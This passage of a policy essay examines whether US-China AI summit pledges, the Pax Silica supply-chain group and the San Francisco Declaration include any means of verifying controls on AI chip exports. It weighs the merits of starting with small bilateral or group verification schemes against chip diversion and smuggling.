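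The fact sheet's passage on AI has no verification terms and does not mention chips or model weights. It does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or let either side check a report. By 19 November the plan sounded weaker. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear. Before the summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had predicted that a hotline was the most likely outcome and that its value would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

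An incident channel between states could save lives if an AI system attacked a hospital network and nobody knew which country the system came from. But if no state used the channel, that would not show that no incident had happened. The end-use visits that the United States and China arranged in 1998 and 2004 provided more verification, because officials could at least see the goods.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a report from a news aggregator, says Trump told NBC that both sides thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent gave one concrete example the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI.

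Neither remark included a verification method. The promise about military decisions would be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector who examined every chip at a base could not tell whether an officer had considered an attack before approving it. A rule on chip exports is more modest, but customs officers can check part of it.

According to Interfax-Ukraine, Trump told leaders at the same summit that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI, or anything else that might control or restrain the technology. Taken literally, this rules out the draft agreement on superintelligence, but not necessarily checks on trade between a few states. Three days earlier his government had announced new limits on renting American chips to Chinese companies, so he evidently accepts some controls if Washington sets them.

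Export controls such as those limits can also hinder an agreement. China threatened countermeasures the day after the announcement. If Washington asked for inspections of American chips in China while adding restrictions, Beijing would want to know what it would receive in return.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, is a much larger group of friendly states. After its June 2026 summit, it had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The members include South Korea and the Netherlands, so the group brings together the home governments of all the chipmaking bottlenecks described above. That makes it the existing group best placed to track new chips from the factory.

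The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the group's founding text, provides for no inspections, shipping notices or reports. It discusses shared prosperity, investment and trusted partners. Its closest reference to verification is a sentence on the importance of cooperation in enforcing members' "respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed in March that the group had attached no licensing requirements to its offer of technology.

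Ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints it. The signatories want to protect sensitive technologies, which they define to include goods, software and knowledge whose illicit transfer would give hostile actors a significant advantage. Model weights would presumably qualify, although the declaration does not name them. The signatories call protection a "shared endeavor" and promise working groups, but the text again contains no terms for inspection, notification or reporting.

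The working groups could add verification measures. One of the five proposed groups would cover supply chain security hubs, and another would cover security and resilience, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. The signatories also plan a joint list of critical technologies, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*. A common list would be a useful start, because states' records will not match if they define a controlled chip differently. CoCom's members also had a common list, but they added certificates and proof of delivery.

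Singapore's experience suggests that the existing promises require little. Nine days after signing the San Francisco Declaration along with the United States, Singapore was still waiting for some of the information it had requested in the Megaspeed case. A duty to answer such requests would have helped both governments more than a definition of sensitive technology.

One Pax Silica project, a pilot in Panama called Pax Pass, does involve checking goods. It would combine pre-approved, faster processing with cargo verification and automated risk assessment, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bean thinks the project's real-time tracking data could help to enforce export controls on AI chips, and notes that a second phase would include India and Indonesia. Indonesia would be a more revealing test than Panama, because it is one of the five countries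 where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Even there, the project would check cargo only in transit, so someone else would have to check later whether the chips were still where they had been installed.

The group's leaders may not want it to become an inspection body. Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs it, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Verification could still be compatible with his remark, since an honest buyer would benefit from getting a licence faster in return for keeping better records. Pax Pass already offers shippers a similar bargain.

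### Arguments for starting small

Two states can agree faster than a hundred. The waste agreement between the United States and Canada took effect a month after they signed it. Even the draft agreement on superintelligence, which aims for global membership, restricts the power to amend it as narrowly as possible so that it can adapt quickly. But having few parties does not guarantee speed. India and Australia took more than a decade to settle the arrangement for uranium exports. An agreement that is signed quickly will probably leave most of the work still to be done.

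States that trust each other can more easily give each other access to records and buildings. Verification can still be useful to them because companies may cheat even when governments do not. In Southeast Asia the suspected diverters are companies, and Singapore and Malaysia would both benefit from catching them. Friendly governments can cooperate against smugglers using ordinary records and existing chip security. A sceptic can object that such states need verification least and that the rivals who need it most will not agree to it, but this would be a more serious problem if only governments could cheat.

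A small agreement would also show how often two governments' records of AI chips disagree and how many honest operators fail a check. Nobody knows either figure yet, because no two governments are known to run a shared register. A trial with 10,000 chips could measure both within a year. A trial between friendly governments might show only that cooperative companies fill in forms correctly, so the governments should also remove some chips, with the operator's consent but without telling the inspectors, and see whether the inspectors notice. ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run by Argentina and Brazil, shows that a two-state partnership can last for decades, though both countries had plants to inspect and the IAEA soon joined them.

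### Arguments against

Smugglers can reroute chips through a country outside the agreement. Suppose a register between A and B closes a route that carried 1,000 diverted chips a year, and smugglers send 700 of them through C instead. Diversion falls by only 300, even though the records of A and B show none. Supplier states can limit this displacement because they also sell to C and would see a sudden rise in its orders. They could then invite C to join or ask its buyers for more proof. Two importing states without a supplier would not see that rise, so any agreement that aims to reduce diversion overall should include at least one major supplier.

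But a supplier that belongs to the group may dominate it. Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke arrangement of separate bilateral agreements with the United States, and reports criticism that it focuses too much on American interests. An importing state could end up enforcing rules it did not write with evidence it is not allowed to see, as the UAE may do now. However, most importers would face American rules even without an agreement. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, for example, are already subject to a US licence requirement they never agreed to. If they negotiated together, they could ask for shipment notices, access to location data and a hearing before Washington cut off supplies. Washington would have some reason to listen, since Bean warns that Pax Silica will lose its force if partners see no clear benefits.

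The most serious long-term danger is that a small group will drive outsiders into a rival one. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. It also reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs would push Chinese companies to build their own AI supply chain. If they succeed, losing access to American chips will hurt less. In the earlier example, if B lost only 150 by being expelled because it could buy from China, A would have to detect more than 40 per cent of diversions instead of 20.

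Defenders of a small group can answer that, if Bessent is right about China's lag, China cannot yet supply the rest of the world with comparable chips. This answer will weaken as Chinese chips improve, so a supplier group that wants inspection rights in return for chips should negotiate them soon, while buyers still have few alternatives. Defenders can also answer that two blocs could keep compatible registers and confirm particular serial numbers to each other, which requires much less trust than a common inspectorate.
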